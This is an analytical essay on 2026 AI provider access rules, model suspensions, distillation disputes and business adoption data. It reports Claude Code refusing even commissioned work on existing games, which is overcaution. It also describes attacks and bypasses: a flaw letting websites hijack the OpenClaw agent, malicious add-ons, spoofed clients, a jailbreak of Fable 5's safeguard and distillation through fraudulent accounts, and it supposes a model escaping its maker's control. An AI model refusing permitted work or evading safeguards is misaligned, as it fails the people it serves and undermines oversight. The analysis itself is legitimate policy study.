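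On February 27, Google announced that it was readmitting everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools and promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future, but it kept the rule.

VentureBeat thought the timing was significant because OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined OpenAI about a week earlier. Google may have been glad to cut off a tool with ties to a rival. But people who used OpenCode, or an extension they had written themselves, also lost access, so rivalry with OpenAI can't explain the whole policy. Steinberger said Anthropic at least got in touch about problems. Business Today (2026) quoted his post, "Google just... bans?"

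OpenAI chose the opposite policy. After the deal with OpenCode, it extended subscription access to two more coding tools, OpenHands and RooCode. On May 2 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that people could use ChatGPT plans in OpenClaw. The code editor Zed also accepts ChatGPT plans, and its makers thanked OpenAI for continuing to support them in outside tools.

This was also a commercial decision. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend*, a subscriber could pay $23 a month to run an agent doing work that would cost hundreds of dollars through the API. OpenAI was paying the difference, hoping that OpenClaw's roughly three million users would become subscribers. If too few of them do, OpenAI will have the same reason to end the arrangement that Anthropic had in April.

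OpenAI does forbid turning a subscription into API traffic that many people can share. In August, some subscribers noticed that their usage limits had changed, and OpenAI found that most of them had used sub2api, a program that does this. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex and ChatGPT teams, said that OpenAI's fraud controls flag this kind of sharing, while a subscriber who signs in through Pi or OpenCode is doing nothing wrong. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *OpenAI 回应 Codex 使用限制* (2026).

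OpenAI has also begun to formalize this access through *Sign in with ChatGPT*, which lets a partner's tool ask permission to draw on a subscriber's plan. The subscriber decides how much of the plan the tool may use. The feature launched with a limited set of partners, and other developers have to fill in a form to express interest.

### Was there a security reason?

Anthropic and Google could have made a security case against OpenClaw. In January, researchers disclosed a flaw that let any website a user visited take control of the agent and run code on the user's machine. An audit found 824 malicious add-ons among the 10,700 in OpenClaw's marketplace. A breach at Moltbook, a social network for these agents, exposed 1.5 million API tokens. OpenClaw's developers have fixed the flaws in current versions, but many people still run old ones.

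These problems are serious, but they don't explain why the rule applies only to subscriptions. An intruder who takes over OpenClaw can steal an API key as easily as a subscription token, and Anthropic still lets people use Claude in OpenClaw with a key. If Anthropic had wanted to keep Claude away from an unsafe agent, it would have had to ban both kinds of access.

The missing telemetry is also weak evidence of a safety motive. Anthropic handles every request and answer on its own servers, whichever client is used, so its classifiers can check this traffic like any other. API customers routinely use software that sends Anthropic no Claude Code telemetry. The data may well help engineers find bugs, which is the reason Shihipar gave.

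Spoofing does create a security problem, because a provider looks for stolen and resold accounts partly by noticing odd traffic, which is harder if thousands of honest subscribers disguise their software. Resale matters for safety because attackers can buy access that the provider would refuse them. But these risks support a rule against disguise and resale, such as OpenAI's, better than a rule against all outside clients. OpenCode would not need to disguise itself if Anthropic let it identify itself truthfully.

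The remaining reasons, cost and capacity, are legitimate. A company doesn't have to sell unlimited computing at a loss, and heavy users can slow the service for everyone else. Cherny said this openly in April. Developers had more reason to object to the wording of the earlier announcements. Anthropic uses "safeguards" for the filters that block help with bioweapons, and Shihipar used the same word for a measure that protected the price of a subscription. If a provider uses one word for both, developers will take its real safety warnings less seriously.

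### Limits on competitors

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to reverse engineer or duplicate its services, or to use them to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". The ban on competing products applies whether or not the product is dangerous. If Anthropic began selling hospitals a code-checking service, a similar product that another firm had built using Anthropic's services would arguably fall under the ban, even if that firm had never trained a model.

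VentureBeat described two uses of this clause against large rivals. In August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access. OpenAI had reportedly used Claude to benchmark its own models and test safety responses, which Anthropic considered a breach. In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude no longer worked in the code editor Cursor. An xAI co-founder told them Cursor had described this as "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors".

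It is normal for a company to refuse to help its competitors, but the clause is poorly targeted as a safety measure. It restricts careful rivals as much as reckless ones, and it can obstruct safety work, because comparing how two companies' models respond to dangerous requests is a good way to find weaknesses in both.

Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, was an Anthropic customer that also competed with Claude Code. In June 2025 Windsurf announced that Anthropic was cutting off "nearly all of our first-party capacity" for Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf had to withdraw direct access from its free users and ask people to supply their own Anthropic API keys. Paying users got direct access back some weeks later. News reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which would have made Anthropic a supplier to its main rival.

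Anthropic's cutoff of Windsurf can't have been meant to keep a dangerous ability from anyone, because the same people could still use the same models in the same editor with their own API keys. It may have saved scarce capacity, but Anthropic would have needed the same capacity if all those customers had bought keys. Rivalry is the simplest explanation, although Windsurf's statement doesn't prove it.

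### The bar on Chinese-owned companies

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies under Chinese control elsewhere. A company can't use Claude if businesses headquartered in an unsupported region own more than half of it, directly or indirectly. A software firm in Singapore loses access if a Chinese parent owns 60% of it, even if all its staff and customers are there.

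Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives national security as the main reason for the restrictions. Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a foreign subsidiary may find it hard to resist its parent. Anthropic feared that its models could end up helping military and intelligence services. But it also warned in the same announcement that these companies could use distillation to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries, a group that includes Anthropic.

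Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms cost it revenue, which is evidence that it meant the security argument. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions and noted that no other major US AI company had publicly blocked customers because of foreign ownership. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive acknowledged a loss of revenue. A company that cared only about this year's sales would have kept these customers. The lost revenue doesn't rule out a longer-term business motive, because giving up some sales now may be worthwhile if it slows future rivals.

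Majority ownership is also a crude measure of danger. The ban covers a Chinese-owned company that makes accounting software, but it may not cover a company with a 45% Chinese stake, whatever that company does. In Anthropic's defense, it can check who owns a company much more easily than it can find out what an intelligence service has privately asked that company to do.

### Measures against distillation

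Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities on an industrial scale. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A busy programmer might send that many in a few weeks, so most of the accounts could have looked ordinary on their own. A provider would need to compare accounts to find the pattern.

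Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is "a widely used and legitimate training method" that AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It objected to who did the copying and how. Fortune (2026) asked where wrongdoing ends and standard industry practice begins. Using false identities is wrong by any reasonable standard. A company that pays for answers under its own name and trains a model on them breaks Anthropic's terms, but its conduct is much closer to ordinary competition.

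Nathan Lambert made a similar distinction in Interconnects. Lambert found Anthropic's claims too short on detail to be fully believable, and had little sympathy for AI companies that seek government action against laboratories that simply pay for answers. Lambert also suggested why the practice is hard to stop. The most useful training material is probably the model's written reasoning, which reasoning models tend to reveal, and suppressing this tendency completely might make a model much less intelligent. This hypothesis would explain why Anthropic charges developers whose prompts appear to ask for the model's private reasoning.

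The strength of the safety argument against unguarded copies depends on what a copy can do. A distilled model that is good at planning cyberattacks endangers other people, while one that writes good marketing text mainly threatens Anthropic's sales. Anthropic's totals don't separate these two cases.

### The charge over Fable 5

The dispute over motives was fiercest in June 2026, when Fable 5 launched with limits on AI research. Anthropic made the limits visible after a day, but some of the criticism was that it was protecting its lead. That complaint had little to do with whether users could see the limits, so it applies equally to the visible ones.

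Lambert described the treatment of AI research as one of several "market entrenchment tactics" mixed in with reasonable rules. Goldman collected similar criticism from others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, argued that the episode greatly strengthened the view that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, feared that the rule would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The launch came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, so the company had an obvious interest in appearing difficult for competitors to catch up with.

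Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that the rule didn't make the world safer. Anthropic, the leading company, still used its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else's use of it. The most advanced systems would therefore keep improving at the same rate while Anthropic's lead grew, an outcome Howard called "the opposite of the safe path".

Anthropic answered that, as it had said in the system card, it feared speeding up developers who would build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

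Howard and Anthropic were concerned with different dangers. Suppose a company with poor safeguards would build a model capable of serious cyberattacks in 12 months with Fable's help and in 15 months without it. The rule achieves nothing if the main danger comes from the most advanced model in the world, because Anthropic still reaches that capability first, and just as soon. But if the main danger comes from the first careless company to reach it, the rule gives everyone three more months to repair their systems. The delay is shorter if the careless company can get nearly the same help from another provider. With a rival's model, it might need 13 months, so Anthropic's rule would delay it by only one month.

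The reply is coherent, but it justifies a different rule from the one Anthropic wrote. The limit depends on what a developer asks, not on its safeguards. A university group that studies training methods and releases nothing gets the same treatment as a company that plans to publish a dangerous model, and so does a rival with safeguards as good as Anthropic's. If weak safeguards were the only concern, Anthropic could say which safeguards it considers sufficient and give full access to any developer that has them. It would also need an outsider to check whether Anthropic meets its own standard.

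### Four tests of motive

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can compare its access rule with the one a company concerned only about safety would probably have written. Four questions help with this comparison.

- Is the capability unavailable elsewhere? A rule prevents little harm if people can get the same help from another model, or from the same model by paying more.
- Does the company bind itself too? If an activity is dangerous whoever does it, the company should limit its own use or let someone else check it.
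- Is there a narrower means? If the company could prevent the same harm while restricting fewer people, the extra restriction needs another explanation.
- Would the rule make sense without competitors? A monopolist would still want to stop bioweapons research, but it wouldn't need a clause against competing products.

The last question needs care when the feared harm comes from other AI developers. Anthropic couldn't speed up other developers if there were none, so its rule would automatically fail the test. It would be fairer to ask whether the rule would still make sense for a developer that sells nothing and takes no customers from Anthropic.

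The table applies the tests to the cases above. It also includes Fable's cybersecurity filter as a comparison, because that filter has the clearest safety purpose.

| Rule | Unavailable elsewhere? | Binds the company too? | Narrower means? | Makes sense without competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable's cybersecurity filter | Partly: weaker models find the easier flaws | No: Anthropic can use the unfiltered model | Yes, and Anthropic has adopted some | Yes |
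| Ban on subscription tokens in other clients | No: an API key gives the same model | No: Claude Code uses the same plans | Yes: ban only disguise and resale | Yes, to control costs |
| Windsurf cutoff | No: users could bring their own keys | No | Unclear without capacity figures | Only if capacity was short |
| Clause against competing products | Partly | No | Yes: cover only dangerous uses | No |
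| Bar on Chinese-owned companies | Partly | Doesn't apply | Yes, but hard to enforce | Yes for espionage, no for trade |
| Measures against distillation | Partly: only for the newest abilities | No: Anthropic distills its own models | Few, if aimed at fraudulent accounts | Yes, if copies lack safeguards |
| Fable's limits on AI research | Partly | No | Yes: exempt developers with good safeguards | Yes, where safeguards are weak |

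Only the clause against competing products clearly fails the competitor test. It protects the business, and Anthropic would lose little by saying so. The Windsurf cutoff probably fails the test too, although figures showing a real capacity shortage would change that.

The ban on subscription tokens passes the competitor test, because a company with no rivals would still lose money on agents that run all night. It fails the other three tests, which suggests that its purpose is cost control. A rule can therefore pass the competitor test without being a safety rule. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reported a similar restriction. Developers complained that Claude Code had begun refusing even commissioned work on existing games, with no exemptions. Fear of copyright claims would explain this much better than danger or rivalry.

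Whether a company follows its own access rule is a weak test by itself. Even the cybersecurity filter fails it, because Anthropic has to run the unfiltered model to learn what the model can do. The test is more useful for AI research, because Anthropic does the same research that it limits for others and benefits from it commercially as well as scientifically.

The tests don't settle the hardest cases. The ownership bar, the measures against distillation and the limits on AI research all have a real safety purpose, and they all weaken Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely believe the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead. If so, safety and business interest would almost always lead them to the same action, and studying the rules can't show which motive was behind it.

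A case where the safety and business motives conflict would reveal more. Suppose a direct rival proved that its safeguards were as good as Anthropic's and asked for full use of Fable in its research. Anthropic would have a strong business reason to refuse but little safety reason. The nearest example so far is the ownership bar, where Anthropic accepted a large immediate loss for a stated security purpose. That is better evidence of sincerity than anything it has said about AI research, where its rule has lost it little except goodwill.

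Developers can also use a rule's likely motive to judge how long it will last. A provider can drop a rule about costs when it gets more computers or changes its prices, and OpenAI's generosity toward OpenClaw could end for the same reasons. A rule about danger should loosen when filters improve or the same ability becomes common elsewhere. A rule against competitors will probably last as long as the competition does, and it may start to apply to a small firm when the provider enters that firm's market.

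## What can developers count on when models are delayed, changed or withdrawn?

Understanding a provider's motives doesn't help a developer when someone else decides whether a model is available. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its next model at the government's request. Providers also retire and change models for their own reasons, usually with more warning, and developers have to allow for both when planning a product.

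### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, in which the government ordered it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit for government records, puts the time to comply at ninety minutes.

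The order restricted access by nationality because of how US export law works. Once the government puts a product under export control, anyone who provides it to a foreigner abroad needs a federal license. As the law firm Steptoe explained, giving a foreign national access inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. Giving access to a Canadian engineer in Boston therefore requires a license, just as it would for one in Toronto. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

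The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic found that much weaker models could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

Customers had to wait for the next two weeks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that G7 leaders did not discuss the directive at their mid-June summit in France, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended. On June 23, Legion LegalTech sued the government. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and relied on Anthropic's models. Legion is American, but The Next Web (2026) reported that its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that it had a "contractual right and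 license" to use Fable 5, though the government had never promised Legion anything.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organizations. Fable, the version Anthropic had made safe for general use, remained unavailable. Restoring Mythos 5 first may have been easier to administer, though it seems backward as a judgment of danger. The government could approve a short list of known organizations, but Anthropic had no quick way to sort Fable's users by citizenship.

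The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an added classifier, at first only on Anthropic's own services. Customers who got the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, as did Anthropic's international security partners. Subscribers could use up to half their weekly limits on Fable 5 through July 7, and after that they needed usage credits.

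Online services often promise to be available 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of outage a year. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days, about fifty times that allowance. The harm to each customer depended mostly on how well it had prepared. For example, the ten-person firm that checks hospital software would have produced somewhat worse reports that weekend if it had built its service to be able to switch to Opus 4.8, and no reports if the service could run only on Fable 5.

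### What ended the suspension?

Most of the public evidence about the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling it a mistake. Some outsiders also thought it was a mistake. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing center agreed that the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

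Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no company could release models, because every provider's safeguards have such weaknesses. This argument is persuasive if the jailbreak was the government's only reason. But the letter gave no specifics, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, so outsiders can't rule out that officials knew or feared something more.

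Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted the same principle but called what the administration had built "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

Developers also can't tell why the model came back. By June 30, Anthropic had trained the new classifier, but it had also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. If the classifier was the deciding factor, a provider that fixes jailbreaks quickly is a safer choice. But if it was the promises, developers would have to judge how well each provider gets on with Washington,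 which a ten-person firm can hardly do.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was unavailable, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (June 25, 2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

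OpenAI agreed. On June 26, it opened the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to about 20 customers, whom it didn't name. They could use the models through the API and the coding tool Codex, but not in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the preview was for partners and organizations that had an OpenAI account representative, so a small firm without one couldn't get access.

Accounts differ slightly on who chose the customers. AsiaOne wrote that the administration had approved them, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Either way, the limit wasn't OpenAI's idea. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch that day. OpenAI publicly objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and others, but it accepted the limit as the surest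 way to a broad release.

On July 8, the administration approved a broad launch. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gave July 9 as the date of public access, and the model became generally available 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had said only that this would happen "in the coming weeks", and it met that timeframe.

A delay of this kind does less damage than a withdrawal, because nobody has built a product on an unreleased model. Developers waiting for GPT-5.6 could still use GPT-5.5. But the approved customers got almost two weeks' head start over competitors who had no way to apply. US Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight."

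### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

Both interventions came within weeks of an executive order that was supposed to make such decisions more regular. President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It sets up a process for what it calls covered frontier models.

The government first uses a classified method to test how good a model is at cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether the model is above the threshold. If it is, its maker can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Everyone else would get the model only after that.

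The order's 30-day limit covers only the time before the trusted partners get access, although news reports often describe it as a review of up to 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so an ordinary developer could wait longer than 30 days. If the government took the full 30 days and the partners had the model for another three weeks, the hospital firm would wait more than seven weeks.

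The order describes participation as voluntary, and one clause states that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the government stopped Fable 5 using export controls, a separate power, so the action didn't contradict that wording. Another clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer couldn't go to court over the promise that participation is voluntary.

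#### From June to November

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework, and they finished around the end of July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in early August that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Open-weight models are exempt, which seems odd for a scheme meant to prevent harm, because no government could recall them after release. The exemption also means that users of open-weight models face one less source of delay.

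Officials told a handful of technology companies that they would not publish the framework. According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that companies outside those briefings wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Protect Democracy filed four requests for records about the framework and a related cybersecurity program. Three weeks later it had received no documents, and it asked a court to speed up the process. It pointed out that the executive order called for classifying only the testing method. It also argued that businesses were making "irreversible commitments under rules they cannot see".

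CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still not public on September 10. It was still not public on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) asked, among other things, which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still withholding it.

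The government's influence may also extend to the trusted access programs. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists of Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. If the report is right, a security firm could meet every condition a provider has published for early access and still be denied because of a condition it has never seen.

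#### Is it a licensing system?

Critics with different politics have called the result licensing in all but name. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. It cites as evidence that OpenAI agreed to its limit two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute expected the rules to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the previous administration's.

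Legally, the critics overstate the case, because a company that declines to take part breaks no rule. But their description fits the incentives well, because any company that considers declining knows how quickly the government can use export controls. The Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main complaint was that the public can't tell a security decision from a political favor or a punishment when the rules are secret. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of Claude, so it isn't far-fetched to suspect punishment.

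The review system hasn't visibly slowed model releases since the summer. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI released several models in between. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows how long each model waited for review, or whether any failed.

Government review doesn't have to be secret. RUSI compared the US order with the European Union's AI Act, whose published articles let the AI Office demand documents from providers and evaluate their models. A European official could still delay or restrict a model that a developer depends on, but the developer could read beforehand what the official is allowed to do.

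### What can a provider promise under such rules?

No US provider can honestly guarantee that a top model will be released on a given date or stay available. Providers also can't promise advance notice of a government order, since Anthropic itself got only ninety minutes. A contract that guarantees access "subject to applicable law" is accurate, but it doesn't help the hospital firm estimate how likely an interruption is.

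A provider can promise customers how it will respond to a government order. It can tell them immediately which models are affected, as Anthropic did on June 12. It can also keep an older model running as a substitute, stop charging for what it no longer delivers, and let customers out of long commitments. It can even promise to resist the order. RUSI cites Microsoft, which pledged to its European customers in 2025 that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. A lawsuit might well have taken longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable, but such a pledge makes an order harder for the government to give.

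Providers could also prepare to cut off only the users a restriction covers. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 running for US citizens. Another law firm's briefing, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, concluded that AI companies and their customers should now consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Steptoe warned that, at the extreme, such controls could lead global firms to decide which lawyers may use which tools by citizenship instead of role.

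That would be a heavy burden for the sake of continuity. Providers' existing identity checks mostly cover one person per account, while an export rule applies to everyone who uses the model. If two of the hospital firm's ten employees were foreign nationals, keeping the other eight working during a suspension would require the firm to record everyone's citizenship, prove it to the provider and keep the two foreign nationals from doing their jobs. The firm would probably do better to spend the effort on a tested substitute, which would also help in an ordinary outage.

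### Retirements and fixed versions

Government orders of this kind are rare. Developers more often lose a model because the provider retires it. Providers can make firm promises about retirement because they choose the timing.

The basic protection is a fixed version of a model. A developer's software requests a model by name. Some names always refer to the same trained model, while others, such as those ending in "latest", refer to whichever model the provider currently recommends. If the hospital firm uses a fixed version, it can compare this month's report on a booking system with last month's and know that any new finding comes from the code. If it uses a name that can switch to a newer model, it gets improvements without any work, but the model may change on the morning of a deadline.

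By the end of 2025, the three largest American providers had published retirement policies. Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI kept a public list of models it planned to shut down, with dates and suggested replacements. Google separated stable models from previews, which it could withdraw with two weeks' notice. It also promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind a "latest" name.

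A small firm may have time to replace a model with 60 days' notice but not with two weeks'. Suppose the hospital firm needs three weeks to test a replacement and two more to get its customers' approval. With 60 days' notice it finishes more than three weeks early, but with two weeks' notice it's still testing when the old model is withdrawn. Neither period covers a contract signed in March that runs through the winter, so the contract should let the firm change models.

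Change logs give developers a record of what's new. OpenAI's *ملاحظات الإصدار* (2026), the Arabic edition of its release notes, shows that the same release can affect two groups of customers differently. On October 26, OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra to the API under a new name, gpt-6.1-terra, so an existing product stays the same until its developer chooses to use the new model. In Codex and ChatGPT, OpenAI rolled the model out gradually, and some subscribers might see Terra in place of a setting for another model, Sol. OpenAI disclosed this in the notes, but a subscriber who hadn't read them could easily have missed the difference.

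### When the model stays the same and the product changes

When a developer uses a fixed version, the trained model stays the same, but the provider can still change the filter in front of it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in July and again in August. In a finished application such as Claude Code, the provider also controls the model's standing instructions, how long it reasons before answering and how much of the conversation it keeps.

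In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users complained that the tool had become forgetful and careless, and some suspected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the model. In late April, Anthropic said it had traced the complaints to three changes in the product. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program look frozen. A bug had then kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new instruction to be brief had made the model's code worse. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three, and said that the API did not have these problems.

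The users were right that something had changed, but those who blamed the model were wrong. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, partly because it is unflattering. Two of the three causes were deliberate decisions that Anthropic could have announced clearly on the day they took effect. Users who cared more about quality than speed could then have raised the reasoning setting again instead of spending weeks wondering what was wrong. The announcements wouldn't have prevented the third cause, a bug Anthropic hadn't noticed, but they would have left fewer possible causes to check.

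This is also a practical reason to build on the API. A developer who writes the instructions and chooses the reasoning setting can keep both fixed. Using the provider's own application with a subscription saves a lot of money, but the provider can change these settings at any time.

### Changes that developers could see coming

Anthropic handled the original release of Mythos more predictably. In April 2026, it gave a limited group access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and told everyone else that it aimed to release models of this class once it had adequate safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a public version followed in less than three months.

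Anthropic had given a condition instead of a date, which was less convenient for developers, but they could still learn a good deal from it. The hospital firm could work out in April that a public version would come with strong filters, which would probably interfere with security work, and that it should start gathering evidence to apply to a trusted access program. The weakness was that Anthropic alone decided when the condition had been met, and the government disagreed with its decision three days later.

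RUSI traces staged release to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in successively larger versions to give people "time to assess the properties of these models". OpenAI eventually released the full model to everyone, but Glasswing led to two permanent tiers. Mythos 5.1 was still available only through trusted access programs by September, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Developers therefore have reason to ask whether the last stage of a staged release will include everyone.

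Anthropic was also careful when it introduced a measure against distillation in September 2026, applying it only to new accounts at first. Existing products kept working, and their developers had time to prepare in case it was extended to them. New customers could design their products with it in mind from the start. Beginning with new accounts also made sense for security, because anyone who copies Claude through fraudulent accounts has to open new ones as they lose the old ones. For a while, two firms doing the same work were treated differently because of when they signed up. That is unequal, but the reason is clear and unrelated to a firm's size or connections.

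### Will the best models be for sale at all?

A provider could keep every promise about the models it sells and still put developers at a disadvantage by not selling its best ones. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos-level ability from the public until it had safeguards it considered adequate, which took less than three months. If adequate safeguards for a later model took longer, a provider might keep that model for internal use only.

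Keeping a model inside the company would prevent customers from misusing it, but it wouldn't help if the danger is that the model escapes the company's control.

Developers would find an internal-only model harder to plan around than Fable 5's suspension. Trusted access programs wouldn't help, because there would be no access to apply for. The provider could still use the model to improve its own products, so a small firm might have to compete with software built by a model it couldn't buy. A retirement policy wouldn't help either, because it protects only customers of released models.

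A developer can't prevent this, but it can design a product that is worth selling with the models available today.

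## Do restrictions drive developers away?

A developer who objects to a provider's rule can leave or complain, options the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When developers leave, the provider loses money but doesn't learn from their departure what went wrong. It can learn that from complaints, but it can also ignore them, especially if the developers complaining have no better alternative.

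Many developers complained during the disputes of 2026, but there is much less evidence that they left. In the best public data, more American businesses paid Anthropic after each dispute than before it. This makes a mass departure of business customers very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the restrictions were harmless, because Anthropic might have grown faster without them.

### Business spending around the disputes

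The data come from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for US businesses. Each month it publishes the share of those businesses that paid each AI provider.

| Month | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% | |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | Anthropic blocks third-party clients |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | Claude plans stop covering OpenClaw |
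| May (new method) | 41.0% | 39.5% | |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | Fable 5 launches with a hidden safeguard and 30-day data storage, then disappears |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | Fable 5 returns |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | |

The jump between April and May is partly due to a change in Ramp's method. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Ramp then began capturing more large-company spending, as its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains. Ramp reported a rise of 2.5 points for May, so April would have been about 38.5% under the new method.

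Ramp's data is weak evidence about the January block. The block mainly affected people with flat-rate plans, and the data doesn't include programmers who pay for a plan with a personal card. Claude Code was also quickly becoming more popular at the time. VentureBeat dated its surge to December and the first days of January, and quoted a developer who suspected that some of its popularity came from people using other clients that spoofed it.

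A rising share can also hide departures. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) puts cancellations at around 4% of customers a month for both companies. Out of 1,000 businesses, Anthropic's customers rose from 167 to 195 in January. At the usual rate, about 7 left and 35 joined. If the block had doubled cancellations to 13 and 41 had joined, the total would still have been 195.

The June figures cover businesses better, but the hidden safeguard, the storage rule and the government's order all came within four days, and monthly data can't separate their effects. Customers also had Fable 5 for only three days before it became unavailable, so few could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A business that canceled on June 13 would still count as a customer for June, though not for July, when Anthropic's share rose again.

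Anthropic's monthly gains shrank over the summer, from 2.5 points in May to 1.4 in June, 1.1 in July and 0.3 in August. A shortage of new customers across the market explains this better than delayed anger at Anthropic over the events of June. OpenAI barely grew in those months either, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that business adoption of AI was slowing in general. Anthropic gained another 1.1 points in October.

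### Staying with Anthropic but avoiding Fable

Customers can also keep paying a provider while avoiding its most restricted model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* looked at what businesses bought in the month after Fable 5 returned. Fable made up 6% of the tokens they bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models, while GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of the spending. Ramp thought Fable's real share was probably even lower because the sample leaned toward technology companies.

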